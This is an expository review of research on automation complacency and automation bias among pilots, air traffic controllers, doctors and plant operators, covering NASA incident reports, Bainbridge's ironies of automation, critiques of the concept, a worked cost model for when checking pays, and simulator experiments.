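# Automation complacency among expert operators in aviation, medicine and industrial control

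## What automation complacency is and how it is recognised

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than the situation warrants, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. It often affects skilled people, and the systems involved usually work well. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have looked for it among pilots, air traffic controllers, doctors and plant operators, and recently among people who supervise AI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks).

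A US Air Force Reserve crew described automation complacency in the 1970s. They were flying a C-130 transport on autopilot at an assigned altitude of 18,000 feet, during a trip of more than eight hours with five stops. When a controller asked them to verify their altitude, they compared their altimeters and found the aircraft at 17,000 feet and sinking at about 150 feet a minute. If it had sunk at that rate throughout, the altimeters had shown the error for more than six minutes. The crew member who reported the incident explained that after hours of perfect performance by the autopilot "there is a tendency to omit altitude from your scan". NASA published the account in July 1978 and remarked on how dependent people become on automatic devices that usually work. The pilot flew for an airline in civilian life, and the C-130 lacked the altitude alerter that US rules had required on civil jets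 since 1972.

### From incident code to research subject

The C-130 account reached NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which also brought the word "complacency" into the study of automation. In August 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US flying, agreed with NASA to set up a confidential scheme in which anyone in aviation could report a hazard or a mistake, and it opened in April 1976. NASA's analysts removed the names before filing a report, and the regulator offered a limited waiver of punishment. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, about 62 per cent from pilots and other aircrew and 34 per cent from air traffic control staff.

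They were already worried about automation, and wrote that its spread had brought human-factors problems whose potential for serious trouble people might not fully understand. One of their examples came from the Miami air traffic control centre, where radar processing stopped for five minutes one day in May. The indicator meant to show that the display had frozen also failed, so the picture looked normal and controllers had no sign that anything was wrong.

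Complacency became one of the codes analysts used to sort such reports. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, traces the definition to the system's coding manual, which Billings and four colleagues wrote in 1976. It defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This combines a feeling, a lapse in conduct and a judgement that the operator had no good reason to feel safe. An analyst working from a short narrative can often identify the lapse, but the feeling is harder to establish.

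The C-130 case belongs to a small study that shows the difficulty. NASA's analysts searched 6,511 reports for trouble with altitude alerters and found 32 occurrences, all of which involved aircraft straying from an assigned altitude. They cited distraction in 23 of these, problems of crew coordination in 11 and complacency in one. It would be rash to conclude that complacency was rare. Pilots can usually say what distracted them, and few people write in to report that they were self-satisfied. Who noticed the error is easier to establish: an air traffic controller in 18 cases, the pilot flying in three. (Crews who caught their own drift early had little to report, so the proportion is probably skewed.)

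In 1981, the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener published a paper whose title asked whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. He defined it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Prinzel recounts that Wiener had seen how often the term appeared in incident reports and accident analyses, and that he called for research that could lead to countermeasures. Wiener also surveyed 100 airline captains, but a survey can establish what experienced pilots believe about their work, not how often they look at an altimeter. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. According to SKYbrary's *Complacency*, critics still object that the term lacks a precise definition.

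Practitioners have shifted their emphasis towards operators' conduct. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) treated automation complacency as another name for overconfidence in automation, and defined it as an operator no longer supervising and monitoring appropriately. The article drew on a survey at one airline, where more than three-quarters of the pilots who responded had flown their aircraft type for over two years.

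### A working definition

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed Wiener's call. Their working definition has three conditions, none of which is a feeling. Someone must be monitoring an automated system, they must monitor it less often than some standard requires, and performance must suffer in a way that an observer can see. The C-130 flight meets these conditions because the crew had an autopilot to monitor, they let the altimeter drop out of their scan (the regular sweep of the eyes), and the aircraft ended up 1,000 feet low.

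Diagnosing complacency under this definition requires first deciding how often a competent person should check. That is easy for a checklist item but hard for a display that has been right for six hours. The definition also misses people who check too little when the machine works. If the autopilot had held 18,000 feet, there would have been no incident to record, even though the crew had neglected the altimeter just as much.

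### Automation bias, and errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is closely related to complacency, but it concerns how people use an automated system's output rather than how often they check the system. People show it when they use that output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classed both as "misuse", meaning overreliance that can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap because both depend on where a person's attention goes.

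One of the two kinds of mistake that automation bias can produce is the omission error, a failure to act because the automation gave no alert. An example is the crash of a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 at Detroit in August 1987, which Prinzel describes. The crew took off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. They had not used the taxi checklist, which was meant to catch this mistake, and the take-off warning system was not working, so it gave no alert. The wings struck a light pole half a mile beyond the runway. One person survived the crash. Prinzel reads the accident as partly the result of complacent reliance on automation. The facts show only that the crew skipped a check and that no alarm warned them. Whether they were relying on the alarm has to be inferred, because investigators could not interview them.

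A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. Suppose a doctor correctly reads a heart tracing as normal, then sees that the computer has labelled it a heart attack and changes the diagnosis to match. Inattention does not explain this error very well, because the doctor had read the tracing and could still check it, but accepted the computer's label instead. Inattention is a better explanation when someone busy with another task is misled by a warning system's silence.

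### Supervising a machine

Complacency presupposes supervisory control, a job in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed. The C-130 pilot chose an altitude and engaged the autopilot's altitude-hold function, then had altimeters to watch and a way to take back the controls. Prinzel notes that concern about moving pilots into this role goes back at least to Sheridan and Farrell in 1974.

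A supervisor also has to know what the machine is set to do. Mode confusion means believing that the automation is in one operating state when it is in another, and it may have played a part on the C-130. The pilot distinctly remembered engaging altitude hold. But when the crew saw the altimeters, they immediately disconnected the autopilot without checking whether altitude hold was still on, so nobody could say afterwards whether the device had failed or been in a different mode.

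Jobs of this kind differ in their degree of automation, which is how much of the task the machine does, from showing information to choosing and carrying out the action. For example, an altimeter only displays the altitude, and the pilot does the rest. An altitude alerter compares the altitude with a value the pilot has entered and signals with a sound or light. An autopilot with altitude hold moves the controls itself, and the pilot may go an hour needing the altitude only to check the autopilot.

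How much operators should check a system depends on how reliable it is. Their trust is calibrated when they rely on the system as much as its reliability in the situation warrants, and they can trust it too much or too little. The altitude alerters of the mid-1970s gave the same signal when an aircraft approached its chosen altitude as when it strayed from it, and crews on short routes might hear it many times in one flight. One crew in NASA's collection descended through their assigned altitude, heard the alert and took it for the routine one. They caught the mistake within a few hundred feet by comparing the altimeter with their clearance. They had learned to discount a device that was right, the opposite of the C-130 crew's reliance on one that was failing. In September 1977 the regulator changed its rule so that airlines could drop the sound on approach and keep it for real deviations.

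"In the situation at hand" is the most demanding part of the definition. A pilot has good reason to trust an autopilot that has held altitude on a thousand flights, but that record doesn't help on the flight where altitude hold drops out. The pilot can only know whether it is working on the current flight by checking the altimeter.

### Two senses of a trusted operator

People also speak of trusting the operator, which can mean quite different things. An employer may trust an operator because others vouch for their honesty and competence, based on a licence, references and a clean record. Or the employer may trust the operator's checking, and expect that they will probably notice if the machine goes wrong.

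A captain's report that NASA published alongside the C-130 account shows how far apart these can be, though the unchecked work was a colleague's rather than a machine's. The captain returned to the aircraft and asked the first officer whether they had their clearance, the route and altitudes approved by air traffic control. The first officer said they were cleared as filed. The captain compared the two pilots' copies of the filed route, found that they matched, and took off. During the flight, a controller asked whether they were flying a particular arrival procedure. They were not, although the clearance had included it. The first officer, who did not know what the procedure's name meant and could not find it in the charts, had left it out when reading the clearance back, and the clearance office had accepted the incomplete read-back.

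The captain felt let down by an "otherwise very trustworthy, competent first officer", and there is no reason to doubt that description. A call to the clearance office would have settled the matter, but the captain thought well of the first officer and felt that checking would be an insult, leaving the first officer thinking "this guy doesn't trust me". The captain therefore expected not to question the next clearance either, from this first officer or any other, and to worry about it instead.

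Barber, whose work on trust Prinzel summarises, distinguished three kinds of technical competence that one may expect of a person or a machine: expert knowledge, technical facility and everyday routine performance. Examinations and references mostly test the first two, but checking a machine's work is routine performance, done while other work is waiting. The evidence on automation complacency concerns this checking, not operators' honesty, and is compatible with their being very good at their jobs. Parasuraman and Manzey report that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. An operator's honesty and expertise are therefore not sufficient grounds for relying on that person to catch a machine's mistake.

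### What each kind of evidence can show

Whether an operator will catch such a mistake has to be tested, and researchers have done this in several ways. Theories of attention and trust can predict when people will look away from a machine, for instance after a long run without failures or when other tasks compete for their attention, but not how large the effect will be in a particular cockpit or clinic.

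Experiments give the firmest ground for saying that automation caused a lapse, because the experimenter decides when the machine fails, knows that the signs of failure were on the screen, and can compare groups who differ only in the automation they had. But experiments are also artificial. Good autopilots seldom fail, while a laboratory failure has to happen during the session. In an early air traffic study by Thackray and Touchstone, which Prinzel describes, the automated aid failed twice in two hours.

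Accident and incident reports show professionals working with real stakes, but they are much weaker evidence of causes. Barnhart, Billings and colleagues (1975), in *A Method for the Study of Human Factors in Aircraft Operations*, set out the limits before the reporting system opened. An investigator can state how often a factor accompanied an error, but cannot prove from such data that the factor produced it. They also warned against treating a bad outcome as obvious evidence of a mistake. Their example was a private pilot who flew home non-stop from Wisconsin to Ohio, ran out of fuel five miles short of the airfield and came down in a farm field. The pilot's decision would have been reasonable, rather than careless, if the gauges read too high near empty, the manual gave too little information or the wind forecast was wrong. Similarly, a missed failure is little evidence of complacency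 until someone shows that the signs were there to see and that a reasonable check would have caught them.

Barnhart and colleagues also observed that departures from expected performance happen frequently in operational flying, and that the vast majority do not seriously affect safety unless other factors are present. Relying on accident files alone therefore leaves out the many departures that had no serious effect. To find out how often people skip a check, researchers need records of routine use, such as logs of which alerts doctors override or how quickly an operator approves a machine's proposals. These logs cover large numbers of uneventful cases and record what people did rather than what they remember doing. However, they usually lack an independent account of the right answer, so researchers often cannot tell whether an approval after two seconds was a lapse or the sound judgement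 of someone who needed no longer.

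## Why skilled people check reliable machines less

A two-second approval can be a lapse or sound judgement, depending partly on why the person stopped looking. Most explanations describe reduced checking as a human weakness that automation brings out. Some researchers reply that it is sensible to check a reliable machine less often.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers hold variables such as temperature and flow at set values. She began by noting that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away. They cannot automate all of it, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.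 These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill with the controls. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Fine timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. When they take over, they may make the process swing and then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are the cause. This happens when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge concluded that the operator at that moment should be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to produce the opposite.

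Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often and come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Losing a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice is called deskilling, and researchers have since measured it in routine work. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has had no such time and acts on very little information.

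Bainbridge thought that monitoring was no easier. Citing Mackworth's laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The Miami controllers with the frozen radar picture were in this position. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects, so that no trend appears on the instruments until the process is beyond control.

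Her most radical argument is that the person monitoring a computer may not be competent to judge its decisions. Engineers install a computer because it can decide faster than a person or take more factors into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the engineers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve the computer's decisions.

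This argument is strongest where checking an answer is as hard as producing it, and much weaker elsewhere. A pilot can't follow an autopilot's calculations but can easily see from the altimeter whether it has held 18,000 feet. The half-hour limit also comes from laboratory watch-keeping, and "impossible" may be too strong for a cockpit, where the crew have other things to do and can remind each other to look.

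Bainbridge did not think that operators always defer to machines. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Her remedies included simulator practice and a short period of hands-on control in each shift. But she recognized that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault and that written procedures cannot cover every case. She wrote that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the discipline of human factors, which treats variation in human performance as a liability to control,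 even though few of its standard solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training, because the work itself provides so little practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to people who oversee AI agents, and say that long use of these agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

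### How attention moves to other work

Bainbridge's account of skill explains why an operator might mishandle a failure, but it doesn't fully explain why an operator with intact skills would stop checking an altimeter. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 attention model addresses this second question.

Complacency starts when an operator has several tasks and not enough attention for all of them. A neglected manual task stops or goes wrong, usually at once, but a neglected automated task carries on, so the operator's attention moves towards the manual work. It moves further when the operator trusts the machine or has a heavy workload. The operator now has less information about the automated task, but this has no visible effect as long as the machine works. The manual tasks still get done, so the operator has every reason to do the same next time. After some weeks, the operator may be giving the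 machine very little attention without ever having decided to.

A failure interrupts the process by lowering trust and restoring attention, at least for a while. The model thus predicts a first-failure effect, in which operators handle the first failure of a previously faultless system worse than later ones. It also predicts that people will notice failures better when they have less else to do, which differs from Bainbridge's argument from vigilance. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one, whereas Mackworth's watch-keepers made mistakes when they had little to do except watch. An employer who takes tasks away from a busy operator may therefore reduce complacency but cause lapses in vigilance.

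The model assumes only that operators learn from experience. They need not feel self-satisfied, as the 1976 coding manual supposed they did. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) supports this with a computer simulation of an operator, built as a network of simple linked units that learns from experience. The simulation reproduced the basic decline in monitoring, the effects of task complexity and variable reliability, and the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time. These experimental results were already known when the simulation was published, and accounting for known results is easier than predicting new ones. Still, the simulation suggests that ordinary learning may be enough to produce the pattern.

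### Why people accept a machine's answer

Attention is only part of the explanation, as the case of the doctor and the heart tracing suggests. Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss three proposed sources of automation bias.

One explanation is that people want to save effort, and accepting an automated recommendation tends to be easier than working out the answer themselves. If this is the main cause, people should check more when checking is quick and less when it means opening five screens. Saving effort explains well why a doctor might not look at the tracing at all, but less well why a doctor who has looked at it would still defer to the machine.

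People also credit the machine with superior ability. The doctor may think the software has analysed more tracings than any cardiologist and has probably detected something a human eye would miss. This is often a fair assumption, especially given Bainbridge's point about why engineers install computers. It becomes a mistake when the doctor has evidence that the software lacked or misread, but lets the software's general record outweigh it. To calibrate that trust, the doctor would need to ask how often the software is right about tracings like this one.

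The remaining source is shared responsibility. People working in a group often put in less effort than they would alone, and someone who treats a machine as a colleague may do the same. A pharmacist may check a prescription less carefully because the software also checks it, and the doctor who wrote it may be counting on both the pharmacist and the software. If shared responsibility causes the bias, the bias should shrink when people know they alone must answer for the decision.

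These explanations call for different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. A person who approves a wrong answer in two seconds may be saving effort, trusting the machine over their own judgement, leaving the matter to someone else, or doing all three at once. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary one factor at a time, for example by changing who is accountable while keeping the machine and the task the same.

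### When looking away is reasonable

In 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how their colleagues diagnosed complacency. An operator with many instruments cannot watch them all continuously, and should look more often at those that change quickly or fail often. An operator who rarely checks a reliable system is therefore allocating attention well, but will still miss some failures because they occur between checks.

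Suppose the best possible schedule has an operator glance at an instrument every ten minutes. An operator who follows it will miss, on average, four out of five warnings that stay on the display for two minutes. An experimenter who counted only detections might blame complacency, although the operator had done nothing wrong. To show complacency, the experimenter would have to compare the operator's glances with the schedule.

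The objection also concerns who is to blame. Aerossurance, an aviation safety firm, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If the only sign of a fault lasts two minutes on a display that should be checked every ten minutes, the designer could make the sign last longer or add a sound, while urging the operator to be more careful would achieve little.

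The norm researchers choose for monitoring can change how they interpret a result. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applies this model to previously published data. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable incurred higher penalties for their monitoring than others did. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. The best strategy in the model was also the same at every level of reliability, which is unexpected if reliable systems need less checking. The validity of a norm therefore depends on the penalties it assumes, and researchers who assume different ones may judge the same behaviour differently.

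In some cases, operators check too rarely by any sensible norm. The C-130 crew could have checked their altitude in about a second, and an aircraft at the wrong altitude risks a collision. At the rate they were sinking, a glance every two minutes would have caught the drift within about 300 feet. Perhaps reasonable people could argue for a glance every five minutes, but nobody would choose to wait until a controller asked.

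### The charge that complacency is a folk model

The safety researchers Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a more fundamental criticism in *Human factors and folk models*. A folk model is an everyday explanation that sounds scientific but explains little, and complacency was their leading example. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people readily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

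British railway investigations illustrate the complaint about labels, although the workers concerned were not supervising automation. According to Aerossurance, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005 and classed 75 per cent of them under "complacency and over familiarity". In one near miss outside Doncaster in May 2015, the whole team agreed that complacency had played a part. They had walked back from the site earlier with trains running, without incident, and assumed they could do it again after lunch. Someone could act on that detail, for instance by changing when a team may walk beside an open line, whereas calling it "complacency" adds only disapproval.

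Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending three concepts that the critics had attacked in that paper and an earlier one: mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is going on. They argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiological signs and people's own reports, and can supplement these measurements with computer models. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and can be refuted. For example, if a person reported high trust in a machine but still checked it constantly, that would be evidence against a theory that trust reduces checking.

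This is a good answer for the three concepts it covers, but they do not include complacency. Evidence that researchers can measure trust does not show that they can measure complacency, or that trust caused a particular crew to miss a failure.

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, renewed the criticism and applied it to Parasuraman and Manzey's model. He described a circular argument, borrowed from an earlier critic, John Flach, in which investigators blame an operator's loss of situation awareness on complacency, then cite that loss as evidence of the complacency. Dekker accused US accident investigators of reasoning this way more than once, for example about a crew who took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006 in an accident that killed 49 people. He also described a criminal case in which the prosecution argued that an operator had "lost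 situation awareness" and had therefore been negligent in causing two deaths. He pointed out that after an accident, anyone can find something the operator was unaware of.

Dekker is right that investigators reason in a circle when they infer complacency from a bad outcome. Researchers can avoid this by measuring checking separately from the outcome. An eye tracker can record how often a pilot looks at the altimeter whether or not the autopilot fails, and a computer can log which readings an operator opens before accepting its advice. If people who trust a machine more check it just as often as people who trust it less, the attention model is wrong. Moray and Inagaki showed that nobody can diagnose complacency from a missed signal alone, but Dekker goes too far in writing that they had shown it to be "nonsense". Researchers can measure whether operators check less than a stated norm requires,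 and experimenters using simulated process plants have since compared operators' checking with such a norm.

The word "complacency" can therefore describe a failure to check often enough, but it can't explain one. Evidence could refute the claim that a crew checked the altimeter less often than they should have, provided that someone can defend the standard they are being held to. Saying that they did so because they were complacent adds nothing to that claim. The causes must be something else, such as competing tasks, a long run of success or a display that hides the fault. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended focusing on characteristics of performance instead of uncertain states of mind, and Parasuraman and Manzey's working definition mostly does this, since it mentions no feelings. Dekker's concern about the courts is still a good reason to decide how often operators should check before looking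 at the outcome.

### When a check pays

An example with invented numbers shows how one might set a norm. An operator uses a machine many times. Checking one result takes 2 minutes and catches 80 per cent of failures. A missed failure takes 1,000 minutes to repair, while one that the operator catches takes no further time.

If the machine fails in a proportion *p* of uses, a check saves an average of *p* × 0.8 × 1,000 minutes, or 800*p*. The check takes 2 minutes, so it saves time overall when *p* is greater than 1 in 400. The operator should check every result from a machine that fails once in 100 uses. Checking a machine that fails once in 1,000 uses wastes time, and an operator who never checks it is behaving as Moray and Inagaki would recommend.

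The threshold depends heavily on how much time a missed failure loses. If it loses 100 times as much, or 100,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile whenever the machine fails more often than once in 40,000 uses. The same operator would then be wrong to stop checking the same machine.

However, operators have to judge the failure rate from experience. A run of 1,000 uses without a failure is weaker evidence than it feels, because a machine that failed 3 times in 1,000 on average would still produce such a run about 5 per cent of the time. The run therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. That limit is above 1 in 400, so at this standard of proof the run does not justify stopping the checks even when a miss loses only 1,000 minutes. Stopping would require about 1,200 failure-free uses. For the larger loss it would require about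 120,000, or around 24 years of use at 20 per working day. Few machines stay unchanged for that long, and one version's record may be a poor guide to the next.

A 95 per cent confidence level is arguably too strict for everyday work. An operator who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would, after 1,000 clean uses, put the chance of failure next time at about 1 in 1,000. On that estimate, the operator can reasonably stop checking when a miss would mean losing 1,000 minutes, but not when it would mean losing 100,000, because 1 in 1,000 is then 40 times the threshold. Experience can therefore be a very poor guide when the possible loss is large, even though a clean run feels the same as when the loss is small.

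The calculation also depends on all 1,000 uses having been free of failures. If some failures go unnoticed unless someone checks, an operator who stopped checking after the first 50 uses has evidence from only those 50.

Better automation can still reduce harm even if people stop checking it. Suppose an older machine fails 10 times in 1,000 uses, and an operator who checks every result catches 8 of the failures and misses 2. A newer machine fails once in 1,000 uses, and the operator misses that failure because they never check. The operator now misses 100 per cent of failures rather than 20 per cent, but half as many in total.

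| Over 1,000 uses | Failures missed, on average | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 minutes | Total cost if a miss costs 100,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine, always checked | 2 | 4,000 minutes | 202,000 minutes |
| Newer machine, never checked | 1 | 1,000 minutes | 100,000 minutes |
| Newer machine, always checked | 0.2 | 2,200 minutes | 22,000 minutes |

An experiment that reports only the share of failures missed would make the newer machine look worse than the older one. An employer who counts only total failures might see the improvement but overlook the benefit of checking. If each missed failure leads to 100,000 minutes of lost time, the newer machine without checks loses about half as much time as what came before, but more than four times as much as the same machine with checks.

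The operator can do better still if failures cluster in recognisable cases. For example, 100 of the newer machine's 1,000 uses might be unfamiliar jobs that account for 80 per cent of its failures. If each miss loses 1,000 minutes, checking only the unfamiliar jobs brings the total time lost down to 560 minutes, which is less than checking everything or nothing. But the operator must be able to tell which jobs are unfamiliar, and that takes the kind of working knowledge that Bainbridge expected people to lose once they only monitored.

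## Simulator experiments with pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation researchers have run simulator experiments on complacency since the early 1980s, sometimes with students and sometimes with working pilots and controllers.

### Three tasks at once

Many later studies copied the design of *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Its 40 participants, who were not pilots, completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They had to keep a marker on a target by hand, manage the fuel and monitor the aircraft's systems. An automatic routine caught most system malfunctions, so the participants had to act only when it missed one.

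For some participants, the automated routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine noticed 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82 per cent for those with the alternating routine. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the systems was their only task, participants caught almost every failure with either routine.

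People could therefore see and recognise the failures, and they missed them only when they had other work to do. The effect of constant reliability is harder to explain. The constant group included people whose routine was constantly poor, so its members can't all have relaxed because the routine was good. However, they all had a routine that performed the same way all session. Someone whose routine suddenly starts missing a lot of failures has a reason to look at the systems again, and in the alternating condition this happened every 20 minutes.

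The result partly addresses Moray and Inagaki's objection that a missed signal proves nothing about how well a person is monitoring, because the alternating group caught four failures in five while doing all three tasks. But Parasuraman and his colleagues counted only the failures people detected, so they could only infer that the constant group had looked less often.

Even at its better setting, the routine missed about one malfunction in eight, which nobody would accept in an aircraft. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested a routine that failed only once. Participants doing all three tasks were less likely to notice this failure than to notice malfunctions when they monitored the engines without automation. They were also more likely to notice it in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Participants who only monitored the engines did equally well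 early and late. Complacency in this simulation therefore did not depend on repeated automation failures.

### An early experiment that found little

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, expected people with a computer aid to miss more conflicts. They asked 40 students to watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. The students had to constantly compare numbers to spot conflicts, in which two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude. Half of the students had an aid that announced conflicts, but it did not announce two of them, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Each of these stayed on the screen for 90 seconds.

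The aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students). The unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. The groups differed only in how quickly they noticed the first one:

| Average time to notice the conflict | Near the start | Near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Students without it | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

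The experiment is poor evidence for a first-failure effect, in which meeting one failure makes people readier for the next. The aided students took twice as long as the unaided students over the first failure and about as long over the second. But the aided students were hardly any faster the second time, and the gap closed mainly because the unaided students had slowed down, as people doing this task without help usually did over two hours.

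The design of the experiment also helps explain why the aid did so little harm. The students had no steering or fuel to manage, so little competed for their attention. Parasuraman and his colleagues later found no effect either when monitoring was the only task. Thackray and Touchstone had also told the aided students that the aid would miss some conflicts and that catching these was an important part of their job. They thought this might have kept the students alert. They warned against applying the result to real systems with extremely low failure rates, and suggested long field studies in which experimenters would introduce occasional failures.

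### Pilots and controllers

Thackray and Touchstone (1982), in *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring*, tested 16 instructors from the Federal Aviation Administration's academy. They averaged more than ten years of field experience as controllers, so the study avoids the reasonable objection that students have never learned to monitor anything. The instructors watched a radar screen for two hours and pressed a button whenever an aircraft's altitude went outside set limits. Half of them then corrected the altitude themselves. The others waited for a computer to correct it and were supposed to step in if the computer failed, but it never failed.

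The controllers who relied on the computer were somewhat slower to notice the changes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group of eight missed one change out of 320. This is weak evidence that controllers resist complacency, because groups of eight can reveal only a very large difference. The computer also never failed, so the experiment could not show whether controllers would miss a failure.

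Thackray and Touchstone compared the controllers with 16 students who had done the same task in an earlier study. The controllers were faster throughout, and 14 of them missed nothing, compared with eight of the students. But both groups slowed by a similar amount in the last half-hour, so the controllers' experience did not protect them from the decline.

In 1998, Indramani Singh and colleagues compared pilots with non-pilots on the three-task simulation. The pilots also showed the effect of constant reliability. In 2001, Scott Galster and Parasuraman used more realistic equipment to test light-aircraft pilots who were qualified to fly on instruments. They gave the pilots an engine-indicating and crew-alerting system, which airliners use to display engine readings and alert crews to faults. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with the system than without it.

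In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers on a future system in which pilots would share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. An aid predicted conflicts, in which aircraft would come too close to each other. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it missed one conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid.

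Metzger and Parasuraman also tracked the controllers' eyes. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it, as the attention model predicts. The eye tracking supplies evidence that the 1993 experiment lacked, and it avoids the circular reasoning that Dekker criticised. It does not prove that looking less caused the misses, since the experimenters did not control where anyone looked. A controller who had already fallen behind might both look less and miss more.

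Professional pilots also lapse when they have little to do except watch. UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* describes an experiment by the psychologists Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, who asked 16 commercial jet pilots to monitor a routine, mostly automated flight in a simulator. Schooler said that long, uninterrupted monitoring was draining. Interruptions broke the monotony but also caused lapses, and the pilots' minds wandered even without interruptions.

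### When the machine gives wrong advice

In the experiments described so far, the machine mostly failed by giving no alert. In others, it gave wrong advice while the correct information was on display. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment of this kind with 80 students, who tracked a target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

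The aid did not report six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

High confidence in the aid does not explain these errors very well. The students estimated that its instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They also knew that the gauges were perfect, but they still followed the aid despite their doubts about it. This suggests that they acted on its instructions without checking the gauges, or before they had finished checking them.

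The aid nevertheless improved their overall score. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100 on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Whether the aid did more harm than good depends on how serious each mistake is, though Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The averages imply that the aid gained the students about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost them about 6 on the 12 where it failed. It was worth having if all mistakes were equally serious. If the mistakes it induced were twice as serious as the ones it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

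Professional pilots also follow wrong advice. In *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), crews on a simulated flight had to decide whether to shut down an engine. One electronic checklist pointed to the wrong engine, and 75 per cent of the crews who used it shut that engine down. Among crews who used a paper checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

The difference is large, but such round percentages could come from very small groups. If each group had four crews, the percentages would mean three crews in one group and one in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about one time in four. The result is best read alongside the later experiments, which point the same way.

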